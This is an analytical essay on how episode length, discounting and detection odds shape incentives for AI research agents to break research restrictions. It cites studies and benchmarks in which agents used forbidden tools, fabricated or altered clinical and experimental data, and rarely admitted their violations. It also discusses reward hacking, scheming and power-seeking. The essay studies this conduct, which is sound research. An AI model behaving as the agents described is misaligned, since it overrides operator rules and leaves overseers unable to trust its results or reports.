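# Episode Length and the Pressure on AI Research Agents to Pursue Restricted Research

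## Episodes, reward horizons and restricted research

A research agent is an AI system that uses tools to plan and carry out research. If someone asks it why a model's accuracy fell after the last update, it can read the code, write and run a test, look at the output and decide what to try next. Companies that build AI already use such agents in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a set of internal measurements, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. Results vary with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model, and OpenAI still describes people as central to the process.

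The people who build and run these agents also put some research off limits. An agent may still gain from doing that research, depending partly on when the benefits come. If an agent trains on tasks that end, and gets no reward for anything that happens afterwards, research that brings benefits only after the end is worth little to it. Some AI safety researchers would like to build on this. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on agents that disregard the future, treats certain agents of this type as a possible route to safe AI.

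### Reward, policy and discounting

Developers train research agents partly through reinforcement learning. In this family of training methods, the agent takes an action, such as running a command or sending a search query. At some point a program, a person or another model gives the result a numerical score, called the reward. A training algorithm then updates the agent's policy, the rule that determines how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation. The policy is stored in the model's numerical weights. The sequence of actions and observations in one run is called a trajectory. An episode usually means a stretch of activity that ends with a score, after which the agent starts afresh.

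Suppose an agent attempts the same coding task twenty times and four of the trajectories pass the tests. In a simple kind of update, the algorithm pushes up the probability of the actions in those four and pushes down the probability of the actions in the other sixteen. It does not examine why the four succeeded. If in one of them the agent found the file of expected answers and copied from it, the update strengthens the copying along with everything else. That is reward hacking: getting a high score by means the designers did not intend. (Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, covers the mathematics of the methods that developers apply to language models.)

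None of this settles what the agent ends up wanting, if it wants anything. Reinforcement learning makes higher-reward actions more likely, but which internal objectives it creates is still an open question, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Scheming AIs* (2023), his report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training in order to get power. One possibility is a beyond-episode goal, which concerns outcomes later than anything the training signal can register. For example, an agent rewarded in training only for finishing the day's experiment might, in principle, come to care whether the whole line of research succeeds next year.

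Rewards that arrive late can also count for less. Designers choose a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that they usually write as γ, and multiply a reward by it once for each step of delay. The amount that training credits to an action is then:

reward now + γ × (reward one step later) + γ² × (reward two steps later) + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward one step away keeps 99% of its value, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37%, and a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. The weights 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so an endless stream of equal rewards is worth as much as 100 undiscounted steps of the same reward. This is why a discount factor of 0.99 is said to give an effective horizon of about 100 steps. A reward at step 101 still counts, because discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually. If the calculation leaves out all rewards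 after an episode ends, their weight drops to zero at that point.

At γ = 1, all rewards within the episode count equally, however late they come. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls agents that themselves value only the immediate reward "time-limited myopic" (its "discount rate of zero" means a multiplier of 0). Myopic training reinforces each action only for its immediate evaluation, not for what follows from it. The essay distinguishes this from myopic cognition, a property of how the finished system thinks. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it, and the essay acknowledges that it is unclear precisely what myopic cognition is.

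### Forbidden subjects and forbidden means

People limited research long before machines could do it. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) used interviews with 41 academic researchers to study knowledge "considered too sensitive, dangerous, or taboo to produce". The corresponding term for AI agents is restricted inquiry, which means pursuing a research topic, or using a method or source, that the agent's developers or operators have forbidden. The definition applies whether or not the prohibition is wise. A company may forbid a database because its contents are dangerous or because the licence is expensive, and an agent that queries it engages in restricted inquiry in either case.

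Some restrictions forbid research on a subject because the developers judge the knowledge itself too dangerous to produce. Examples include how to make a virus spread more easily and how an agent could disable the software that monitors it. An agent can break such a restriction using only public papers and permitted tools.

Other restrictions forbid using a particular source, system or method to answer a question, though the question itself may be innocent. An agent looking for the best settings for a model may be allowed to run any experiment it likes, but not to read the answers to the final test or log in with an employee's password. A standard example from human research ethics is the Nazi experiments on human beings, where the objection is to how the experimenters obtained the knowledge.

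Knowledge of a forbidden subject is often most useful when somebody applies it, perhaps elsewhere and much later, while using forbidden means tends to improve the result of the current task. But an agent designing a vaccine might find forbidden work on transmissibility useful the same afternoon, and a stolen password can stay useful for months.

A detour, as used here, is a period of restricted inquiry that an agent undertakes because it would help with the assigned task, whether the restriction covers a subject or a means. Its lead time is how long it takes to begin helping with the task. Opening a file of test answers has a lead time of seconds. Learning a forbidden field from scratch and then applying it could have a lead time of days. Restricted inquiry that an agent pursues for a beyond-episode goal, with no benefit to the task, is not a detour.

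### Four lengths that are easy to confuse

People who say that an agent has a "long horizon", or works in "long episodes", may have any of four quantities in mind.

Carlsmith's report defines the intuitive episode as a natural-seeming unit of work that designers call an episode and reward at its end, such as a game of chess for a chess program or one interaction with a user for a chatbot. It defines the incentivized episode as the span of time after an action within which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. Its length is the reward horizon, which is how far ahead an action's consequences can still change the training signal for that action. Carlsmith points out that if training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, the reward horizon could have been far shorter than six months but not longer, because no update could have responded to anything after training ended.

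The intuitive episode is whatever designers choose to call an episode, but they have to work out the reward horizon from the details of the training process. Experiments with simple agents have produced cases in which the two differ. Carlsmith acknowledges that the incentivized episode, as he defines it, is hard to measure and, in awkward cases, hard to define exactly. He also worries that readers will take comfort from the intuitive episode instead, since it is close to what most people mean by "episode".

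The task time horizon belongs to a different subject, the measurement of ability. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known estimates, which it obtains by fitting a curve to agents' success rates on tasks of known human duration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes the 50% version as the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. Nothing in that definition refers to how long the AI takes. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the first of the frequently asked questions is whether "time horizon" means the length of time that an agent can act autonomously, and the answer is no: it measures the difficulty of a task. A task must also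 hang together. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, in METR's usage, because a thousand people could do one each. (Abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.)

Running time is how long an agent actually works on a task, measured in clock time or steps. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. OpenAI separately counts running time in "agent workdays" of eight hours of continuous work. According to a Russian-language article on the company's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents now put in 5.7 such workdays per researcher per day. That is about 46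 hours of work every 24 hours, which is possible because researchers run several agents at once. The total does not show how long any one task took, or the span over which training rewarded any one agent.

### One run, measured four ways

In a hypothetical example, a developer is training an agent to find the changes to a training recipe that make a small language model most accurate. The job would take a skilled person about 40 hours, or one working week. The agent runs for six hours and takes a step every 30 seconds, for a total of 720 steps. A program then scores the accuracy of the resulting model. The agent also leaves notes in a shared folder, recording which settings failed and where it found useful data. In a second run, which starts 24 hours after the first began, the agent reads the notes and works for six hours on a related job.

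| Length | What it measures | In this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intuitive episode | The unit of work that designers call an episode | One run, from the brief to the score |
| Reward horizon | How far ahead consequences can still change the training signal | Six hours at most if each run's score affects only that run; up to 30 hours if the first run shares in the second run's score |
| Task time horizon | The human working time of tasks that the model completes with a stated probability | The task is 40 hours long; the model's 50% horizon is 40 hours only if it completes about half of such tasks |
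| Running time | How long the agent works | Six hours, or 720 steps |

The notes make the reward horizon hard to determine. If the developer updates the policy on each run's own score, the first run gets the same credit whether or not its notes help the second. If the developer instead encourages good notes by crediting the first run with the average of the two scores, the first run's first action can affect a reward that arrives 30 hours later. The reward horizon has then grown fivefold, even though the agent's ability and running time are unchanged and the designers may still call each run an episode. If the agent used part of the first run to locate a dataset it had no permission to use, and wrote the location down, the second run's improved score would also reinforce that behavior.

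The horizon also shrinks as the run goes on. With separate scores, an action in the first minute has nearly six hours to raise the score, while an action ten minutes before the end has ten minutes. Slow grading lengthens the horizon. If a human reviewer takes two days to assign the score, the horizon includes any effects of the agent's actions that could sway the reviewer during those two days.

The effect of discounting depends on the number of steps. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the first of the 720 actions receives about 0.07% of the final score's value, so training would barely affect how the agent starts its work. At γ = 0.999, the first action receives about 49%. A developer who relies on a single final score to train the agent to plan therefore has to keep γ very close to 1.

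A model reported to handle week-long tasks may still have a short reward horizon, because it might have learned from short exercises and turned out to be capable of longer tasks. In practice, though, task length and reward horizon are linked, because training an agent on whole six-hour runs and scoring only the end creates a reward horizon of up to six hours, ignoring discounting.

### Does an early end remove the reason?

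Ending the task, and with it the reward, early can remove the training pressure to break a research restriction, depending on the lead time of the restricted work. In the six-hour run with separate scores, a detour with a lead time of eight hours cannot raise the score, and it uses up time that could have gone to permitted work. But a detour with a lead time of ten minutes would be worthwhile in a six-hour run, and cutting the run to one hour would still leave 50 minutes to collect the benefit.

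If "reason" means something the agent wants, the reward horizon may not matter. An agent with a goal that extends beyond the episode could find the eight-hour detour worthwhile regardless of how the detour affected its score. Even the argument about training pressure requires the developer to know where the reward horizon is, and calling each run an episode does not establish that.

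## Why a short reward horizon makes forbidden research less worthwhile

A detour takes time at the start and saves time later, so whether it raises the score depends on how much of the episode remains once the savings begin. A small model with invented round numbers makes this exact. It is an illustration, not a published result or an estimate of how any real agent behaves.

### A ten-day detour

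Suppose that training rewards an agent for the total progress it makes on a research task in T days. Permitted work earns 1 unit of reward a day, so an agent that keeps to the rules earns T. An agent that takes a detour earns nothing during the lead time of k days. After that it works faster and earns 1 + g a day until day T, which gives it (T − k)(1 + g) in total. The detour pays if

(T − k)(1 + g) > T, or equivalently T > k(1 + g)/g.

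Suppose the forbidden research takes 10 days and then makes the agent 50% more productive, so that k = 10 and g = 0.5. The threshold is 10 × 1.5/0.5 = 30 days. In a 7-day episode, the agent would still be doing the forbidden research when the episode ended, and would score 0 instead of the 7 it would get from permitted work. In a 60-day episode, it would work for 50 days at the higher rate and score 75, against 60 for permitted work.

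The threshold is the sum of the lead time, k, and a catching-up time, k/g. After 10 days without earnings, the agent is 10 units behind, and at an extra half unit a day it needs another 20 days to catch up. A bigger gain shortens only the catching-up time. If the detour doubled the agent's productivity, the threshold would fall to 20 days, and if it multiplied productivity by a hundred, the threshold would still be slightly over 10. An episode shorter than the lead time therefore removes the incentive, however large the gain. This is useful because a developer may not know how valuable the forbidden research would be.

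T is the reward horizon, not the running time. If a 7-day run were also rewarded for the results of the next eight weekly runs, and the agent could pass on what it had learned, T would be 63 days and the ten-day detour would be worthwhile. Even in the 60-day episode, the detour is worthwhile only if the agent starts it before day 30.

Training responds only to the scores of whole trajectories. With 7-day episodes, any trajectory containing a detour into forbidden research scores worse than one without it, so training makes the detour less likely even if nobody notices that the agent broke a rule. With 60-day episodes, a trajectory with the full ten-day detour scores better, but training can reinforce the detour only after the agent has tried all of it. An agent that gives up after five days of forbidden research scores 55, less than the 60 it would have earned otherwise, so training discourages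 the first half of a detour that would have raised the score if completed. An agent that plans well may complete the detour anyway, because it can work out in advance that ten days of forbidden research are worth it in a 60-day task.

The model also assumes that all permitted work stops during the detour. If the agent could keep half of it going, it would fall only 5 units behind and the threshold would drop from 30 days to 20. If a spare copy of the agent did the forbidden research without slowing the main work, the threshold would be 10 days, which is just the lead time.

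### The risk of getting caught

If there is a 20% chance that the developer catches the agent and cancels its whole score, the detour's expected reward in the 60-day episode is 0.8 × 75 = 60, the same as the reward for permitted work. The threshold therefore doubles from 30 days to 60.

The minimum episode length at which the detour is worthwhile rises quickly as detection improves. At a 30% chance of getting caught, it is 210 days. At one in three, the detour is not worthwhile in an episode of any length, because a two-thirds chance of working 1.5 times as fast gives the agent the same expected daily reward as before. More valuable detours are harder to deter this way. If the forbidden research tripled the agent's productivity, the chance of getting caught would have to reach two in three before the detour stopped being worthwhile at every length.

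These figures leave out any added risk from a longer episode. If an auditor has a 0.2% chance each day, from the first day to the last, of finding the detour and cancelling the score, the detour is worthwhile only in episodes of roughly 35 to 170 days. In shorter episodes the agent has too little time to catch up, and in longer ones the accumulated risk outweighs the gain. So a longer episode does not always strengthen the incentive, provided the developer keeps checking old work.

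### Discounting instead of a fixed end

A discount factor can also make late benefits count for less, even if the task never ends. Permitted work that earns 1 a day for ever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The detour removes the first k terms of this sum and multiplies the rest by 1 + g, so it is worth γᵏ(1 + g)/(1 − γ). Dividing one by the other shows that the detour pays if

γᵏ × (1 + g) > 1.

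The ten-day detour with its 50% gain is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above about 0.96 a day. At 0.9 a day, rewards that start after ten days keep only 35% of their value, so the detour is worth about 0.35 × 1.5 = 0.52 times as much as permitted work. At 0.99 a day, they keep 90%, and the detour is worth about 1.36 times as much. A factor of 0.96 corresponds to an effective horizon of 25 days, close to the 30-day threshold in the version with a fixed end.

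Designers usually discount per step rather than per day, which can make an agent's reward horizon look longer than it is. For an agent that takes a step every 30 seconds, a discount factor of 0.96 per day is about 0.999986 per step. Even a factor of 0.999 per step preserves less than 6% of a reward's value over a full day, which is far more discounting than is needed to remove the incentive for the ten-day detour.

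An episode can have both a fixed end and a discount factor. With a factor of 0.97 a day, the ten-day detour is worthwhile only if the episode lasts more than about 51 days, compared with 30 without discounting. But discounting alone can't rule out a detour whose gain is large enough. At 0.9 a day, reward ten days away is discounted to about 0.35 of its value, so a detour that tripled the agent's productivity would still be worthwhile, since 0.35 × 3 is slightly more than 1. Ending the episode after seven days would rule out the same detour however large the gain, because the detour takes ten days.

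### Short lead times

If the forbidden research takes 2.4 hours (0.1 days) and gives the same 50% gain, it raises the agent's total score in any undiscounted episode longer than 0.3 days. In the 7-day episode, which was too short for the ten-day detour, the agent would score 10.35 with this shorter detour and 7 without it. The table gives the episode length above which a detour raises the score, assuming no discounting and no chance of getting caught.

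| Lead time | Output rises by 10% | Output rises by 50% | Output triples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 days | 1.1 days | 0.3 days | 0.15 days |
| 1 day | 11 days | 3 days | 1.5 days |
| 10 days | 110 days | 30 days | 15 days |

A developer would have to limit episodes to about seven hours to remove the incentive for the 2.4-hour detour with a 50% gain, and even then forbidden shortcuts that take seconds would be worthwhile.

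The lead time also depends on how fast the agent works, so the limit can weaken as models become more capable, even if the reward horizon stays the same. Suppose a new model learns the forbidden field in one day where the old one needed ten, and gains the same 50%. The threshold drops from 30 days to 3, so learning the field becomes worthwhile in an unchanged 7-day episode.

### Power-seeking and the discount factor

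Knowledge that speeds up later work is useful for many different goals, as are money, computing power and not being switched off. AI safety researchers call such things convergent instrumental goals and often group them as forms of power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) analyses mathematically when ideal reinforcement-learning agents would seek power.

They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions, and each action leads to new states with known probabilities. A reward function assigns a reward to every state, and an optimal policy collects the largest possible discounted total. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there on, across many possible reward functions:

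POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

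The paper compares two actions under every possible rearrangement of rewards among the states. One action "tends" to be optimal over the other if it is better in at least as many arrangements as it is worse.

At a discount factor of 0, only the next reward matters. If the rewards of all states follow the same distribution, a path that opens up many later options is no more likely to be optimal than one that leads straight to a dead end.

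Turner and colleagues prove that, for any discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1, keeping options open tends to be optimal if the environment has a certain symmetry. The futures available after one action must contain a copy of the futures available after the other, plus something extra that is best for at least some reward function. The copy must match step by step, so the agent must be able to reach the extra options without arriving late at the ones it would have had anyway. In the detour model, this corresponds to a lead time of zero, which makes a detour worthwhile at any horizon. The result is therefore consistent with short horizons discouraging detours that take time, even though it holds at γ = 0.1 as well as at γ = 0.99. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that environments rarely satisfy such a strict condition.

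The broader results in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concern a discount factor (γ) of 1, treated as maximising average reward over an endless future. Temporary losses of reward don't affect that average, so only the long-run outcomes the agent can reach matter. Optimal policies tend to keep more of these outcomes available, and so tend to avoid shutdown, which leaves only one. In Pac-Man, a move that lets a ghost kill the player leads to a single "game over" state, while other moves keep thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour staying alive, although most of them don't resemble the game's actual scoring. Delay doesn't matter in the detour model either when γ = 1, because 1 to any power is 1, so a detour of ten days or ten years is worthwhile if it brings any lasting gain.

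Real training falls somewhere between these cases. Power changes continuously with the discount factor, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so at factors close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave to future work whether such an action also tends to be optimal at those factors, but they conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources when the factor is near 1. In the detour model, how close the factor must be to 1 depends on the lead time. A detour that yields a 50% gain is worthwhile only if the daily discount factor exceeds 0.96 for a lead time of 10 days, 0.996 for 100 days and 0.9996 for 1,000 days.

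Even for an ideal agent, the move that leads to more power is not always the best one. In one environment in the paper's appendix, one move keeps three end states open and another keeps only two of those three. The first move leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), but with random rewards it is optimal only a third of the time, because in the other two thirds the agent can reach the best end state by the second move.

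The agents in the theorems run forever unless they enter a state they cannot leave, but an episode can have a fixed end. If every run stops on day 7 whatever the agent does, and training counts nothing that happens afterwards, then avoiding shutdown on day 8 earns no reward. The reasoning about keeping options open still applies up to day 7.

The theorems also describe optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues caution that they have not proved that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. They also note that designers try to choose good reward functions, so weighting all possible reward functions equally may be a poor guide to real ones. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed the assumption of optimality by extending the analysis to other kinds of decision-making, from random choice to choices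 based on learning, but developers still cannot use it to determine what a particular agent will want.

### Choices that power cannot rank

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) asks how much anyone can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. One of its examples is free information, which never reduces an agent's options because the agent can always ignore what it learned and do what it would have done anyway. An agent that maximises its expected utility therefore has no reason to turn free information down. (I. J. Good published a closely related theorem in 1966.) If forbidden research were free in this sense, almost any goal would favour doing it, or at least not count against it. But the research takes time, and the developer may catch the agent. In a 7-day episode, an agent that took the ten-day detour would lose its entire score, because the episode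 would end before the detour did.

Tarsney thinks earlier theorems are too specific to establish that power is useful for a wide range of goals. The theorems in the reinforcement-learning literature assume, among other things, that an agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, or that developers have trained it to do so. He uses decision trees instead, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes, and lets the agent value those outcomes in any way. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the outcomes.

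Some predictions still hold in this more general setting. If one option allows everything that another allows and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first option. If that option extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

Few real choices are like this, because most options close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that when there are three or more possible outcomes, no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what agents with unknown goals are likely to do. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that only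 wants to avoid one disaster prefers the first option, because the second leaves a 1/6 chance of that disaster. An agent that only wants one prize prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of the prize instead of 1/3. No ranking of the two options by power would predict both agents' choices.

The ten-day detour also trades early results for better ones later. Other things being equal, an agent should refuse it if it wants a high score on day 7 and take it if it wants one on day 60. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing what the agent is aiming at and when, not just that knowledge is generally useful. The reward horizon is evidence about those aims only to the extent that training shapes them.

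Tarsney's results are more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute power (the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty) or something close to it. That much control would help with nearly every goal, so an agent might make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it. He expects the theory to have relatively little predictive value in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is dangerous and means giving up other things. He does not claim that the goals of real AI agents will resemble random ones, and he leaves open that an agent could be averse to seeking power.

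### Shah's argument from the length of training

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2021 power-seeking paper, considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but does not expect it by default. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview released in June 2026, he gave the length of training as one of his reasons, stressing that his opinions were his own, not Google's. He was responding to a worry he associates with Carlsmith and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that developers will accidentally teach AI systems to deceive them.

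Shah accepts that this could happen fairly easily, and says it may even be likely. He then assumes that companies will not run reinforcement learning over year-long trajectories, suggesting "a week or a month at most". If so, he argues, we should by default expect a system that looks for ways to get a high score by the end of that period, including by reward hacking. Taking over the world would make sense only for a system with significantly longer-term goals, and he does not think training on short tasks gives much reason to expect such goals.

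The premise about training length is the one most likely to become outdated. Shah introduced it with a "maybe" in an interview dated 4 December 2025. Wiblin, the interviewer, gives a narrower version in a summary, saying that companies are running reinforcement learning "over a week at most" for now. The difference matters because, with a 50% gain and no risk of getting caught, a 7-day horizon makes research detours worthwhile if their lead time is up to about 2.3 days, and a 30-day horizon raises this limit to 10 days. Shah said later in the interview that reinforcement learning over long, multi-step trajectories had only really started that year, to varying degrees at different companies, so his figure comes from an early stage of the practice.

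In July 2026 OpenAI described models that could act over hours, days or even weeks. This doesn't refute Shah's premise, because it describes how long the models can run rather than the length of their training runs. But long-running agents do give companies an obvious motive to lengthen training.

Shah's inference about high scores is less reassuring about restricted research than about takeover. An agent that does whatever gets it a high score within a week would take any forbidden detour that raises its score within that week, unless training penalised it for doing so. It would not need a strange or hostile goal to do this. Shah remarks that most convergent instrumental goals are a good idea whether an agent's final goal is aligned or misaligned. A forbidden dataset could be just as useful to an agent that sincerely wanted to finish its assigned experiment as to an agent that wanted something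 else.

The claim that ambitious power-seeking needs much longer-term goals depends on how quickly an agent could acquire power. If it would take years, an agent that cares only about Friday's score has little to gain from trying. If a far more capable system could do it in two days, a one-week goal might be long enough. Tarsney thinks this kind of opportunity would tempt agents with most kinds of goals. Shah gives no figure for how long it would take. His argument is strongest for agents like those of 2025 and gets weaker as agents can do more in the same number of days.

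Shah concedes that a system that learned to deceive on short tasks might also deceive on long ones, and does not think anyone has an argument that rules this out. An agent that has spent thousands of week-long tasks hiding flaws from a grader could carry the habit into a year-long project, or could acquire goals that extend beyond the reward horizon. The detour model cannot exclude this, because it calculates only what training rewards. Existing examples, including models that already cheat on tests, do not persuade Shah that this outcome is likely. He thinks most reported cases of scheming look more like a model playing a science fiction villain or protecting arguably good values. He considers generalisation from short tasks to long ones worth working to prevent, but would want a further argument before predicting it.

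## When a forbidden shortcut pays within one episode

A short reward horizon removes the incentive for restricted research that takes a long time to produce results, but not for violations that increase reward within the hour. Shortening the episode can make violations more likely if it leaves the agent too little time to finish by permitted means.

### Tight deadlines

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has an hour to finish an experiment and scores 1 if it finishes and 0 if it does not. Using only permitted data, it has a 10% chance of finishing in time. Using a dataset it has no permission to open, it has a 60% chance, but there is also a 20% chance that the developer notices and cancels the score. The forbidden route therefore earns the 1 in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of attempts, nearly five times as often as the permitted one.

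More generally, the forbidden route has the higher expected score if

q × (1 − d) > p,

where p is the permitted route's chance of finishing, q is the forbidden route's chance, and d is the chance that the developer catches the agent. With p at 10% and q at 60%, the developer would have to catch at least five violations in six to remove the incentive. A penalty on top of the cancelled score could also remove it, but if the developer catches only 20% of violations, each penalty would have to cost as much as 1.9 successful runs.

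If the agent has a whole day for the same experiment, its chance of finishing might rise to 70% with permitted data and 80% with the forbidden dataset. The forbidden route would then succeed 64% of the time, so following the rules would be the better choice. Cutting the episode from a day to an hour would reverse this. The pressure to break the rules comes from having too little time for the task, so shortening the episode need not increase it if the developer also shortens the task.

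Training can then make the violation more common, because it reinforces successful runs. If the agent at first opens the forbidden dataset in 2% of its one-hour runs, then out of 10,000 runs, about 96 succeed with the dataset and 980 succeed without it. Violations make up 2% of all runs but about 9% of the successful ones.

An agent that has fallen behind on a 60-day project may find on the last day that only a forbidden shortcut would let it finish on time. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, distinguish this pressure from that of an urgently worded prompt. It builds up during the episode as permitted actions take more resources or time, or become impossible. Two agents running on the same model can therefore face different amounts of pressure, depending on how their work has gone.

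*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested how agents respond to six kinds of pressure, including a deadline. In each of 979 scenarios, an agent has a task and two tools that could complete it. The instructions forbid one tool and explain the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that it did not cause the error. It then receives up to twelve messages of increasing pressure from increasingly senior people. In the deadline version, the time remaining shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour.

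By the highest level of pressure, models had used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had used it in 79.0%. When asked, the models almost always said the forbidden tools were unsafe. Much of their caution seemed to depend on the tool's name. Giving it a harmless-sounding name raised the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the description and warnings stayed the same.

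These results do not isolate the effect of a deadline. The averages cover all six kinds of pressure, and the deadline exists only in the messages. Because the permitted tool never works, p is zero and the forbidden tool is the only way to finish. The runs with pressure also last up to 156 turns, compared with 12 in the runs without it. Since a single use of the forbidden tool at any point counts, some of the increase may come from having more opportunities to use it.

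Agents near a deadline may also cut corners without breaking any prohibition. *Polished but Unresolved* (2026) describes a state in which agents close to their final submission tend to stop early and hand in work that looks complete but does not meet all of the task's requirements. The researchers could detect this state in the models' internal activity and change the behaviour by altering that activity, though they do not claim that this state fully explains the problem.

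*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) puts agents under pressure to meet performance targets in 40 scenarios, including 19 in healthcare and clinical trials and four in scientific research and education. One version of each scenario tells the agent to make sure it reaches the target, and the other only describes the target and what depends on it. In one scenario, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. One model decided with no evidence that the other 25 records were probably data-entry errors, and changed them so that the patients would qualify. In other scenarios, agents invented patient data or replaced the statistical results of failed experiments.

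A panel of four AI models judged each run. The share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and most of the 12 models tested broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs. Some models also broke the rules when the prompt only described the target. Grok 4.20 did so in 56.4% of these runs, and GPT-5.5 did so more often (25.0%) than when it was told to reach the target (17.5%). Li and colleagues caution that the benchmark cannot estimate how often such incidents happen in real use. The 0% result for Claude Opus 4.7 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8.8% of scenarios. Every run stopped after at most 50 steps, so the violations did not require a long run or a distant payoff.

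### Repeated attempts

An agent that fails to get past a restriction can try again if it has time left. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000.

This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which is unrealistic for an agent that can see why the last one failed. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version without that assumption. Suppose the chance of a violation is at least ε at every opportunity, whatever has happened before. Then at most a fraction 1 − ε of the runs without a violation so far get through the next opportunity without one. After n opportunities, at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of all runs have no violation, so the chance of one or more violations is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

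The result assumes that the chance of success on each attempt never falls below ε. If the chance starts at 0.1% and halves after each attempt, because the restriction is sound and the agent is running out of ideas, the total chance of success never exceeds 0.2%. If the agent learns from its failures, the total can grow much faster. With a 0.1% chance on each of the first 100 attempts and 0.5% on each of the next 100, the agent has a 45% chance of getting through, compared with 18% if the chance had stayed at 0.1%. Here n is the number of opportunities to break the rule, which may be far smaller than the number of steps in the run.

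Each attempt also gives the developer a chance to notice the agent. If monitoring catches and stops the agent on 1% of attempts, and 0.1% of attempts succeed, the agent has only about a 9% chance (0.1/1.1) of succeeding before it is stopped, even if the run has no end.

Shorter episodes allow fewer attempts each, but the total across all episodes may stay the same. If every attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, ten episodes of 100 attempts have the same 63% chance of at least one success as a single episode of 1,000. Ending an episode early can still stop the agent from building on its failed attempts, unless it has left notes for the next episode, and can leave it less time to use whatever it obtains.

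Developers commonly include an instruction to keep trying in their agents' prompts. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects rule-breaking in 97 scenarios set in invented organisations. In each scenario, the agent can complete the whole task only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment without the required second signature. The rule appears either in an internal document or in the user's request. Each agent attempted each task with and without a push to finish. The push consisted of instructions at the start to see the work through and up to six reminders if the agent stopped early.

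Across 12 open models, the push raised violations of rules in documents from 32.2% to 43.6%, and violations of rules stated by the user from 4.7% to 8.5%. Models differed widely. For rules in documents, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b went from 64.9% to 89.7%, while GLM 5.3 went from 0.5% to 1.0%. Ignorance of the rule explains few of these violations. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under the push, the relevant text had appeared on the agent's screen before it used any of the work tools. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

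Lee and colleagues also checked whether the extra turns caused the added violations. In a separate set of runs, when an agent stopped, they sent it a notice that did not tell it to continue. The violation rate differed significantly from that of the runs without any push in only one of 24 comparisons. In the main experiment, half of the added violations came before the first reminder. In runs of this length, with a median of 41 tool calls under the push and 22 without it, the instruction to finish seems to have mattered more than the number of chances to break the rule.

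The agents' own reports would have been a poor way to catch violations. Each of the six models with the most violations admitted to them in fewer than half of the runs that Lee and colleagues checked for admissions. A developer who relied on those reports would have a low d in the deadline formula.

The study used only prompts and automatic reminders to push models to persist, and it covered no proprietary models. Training can also make agents persistent, as in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents turned to forbidden methods on tasks they could not solve.

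### Instructions that fade

Agents can also break a rule when they gain nothing by doing so, because the instruction has lost its influence. A language model works from its context, the text of the run so far. As the run gets longer, an early instruction becomes a smaller and more distant part of that text.

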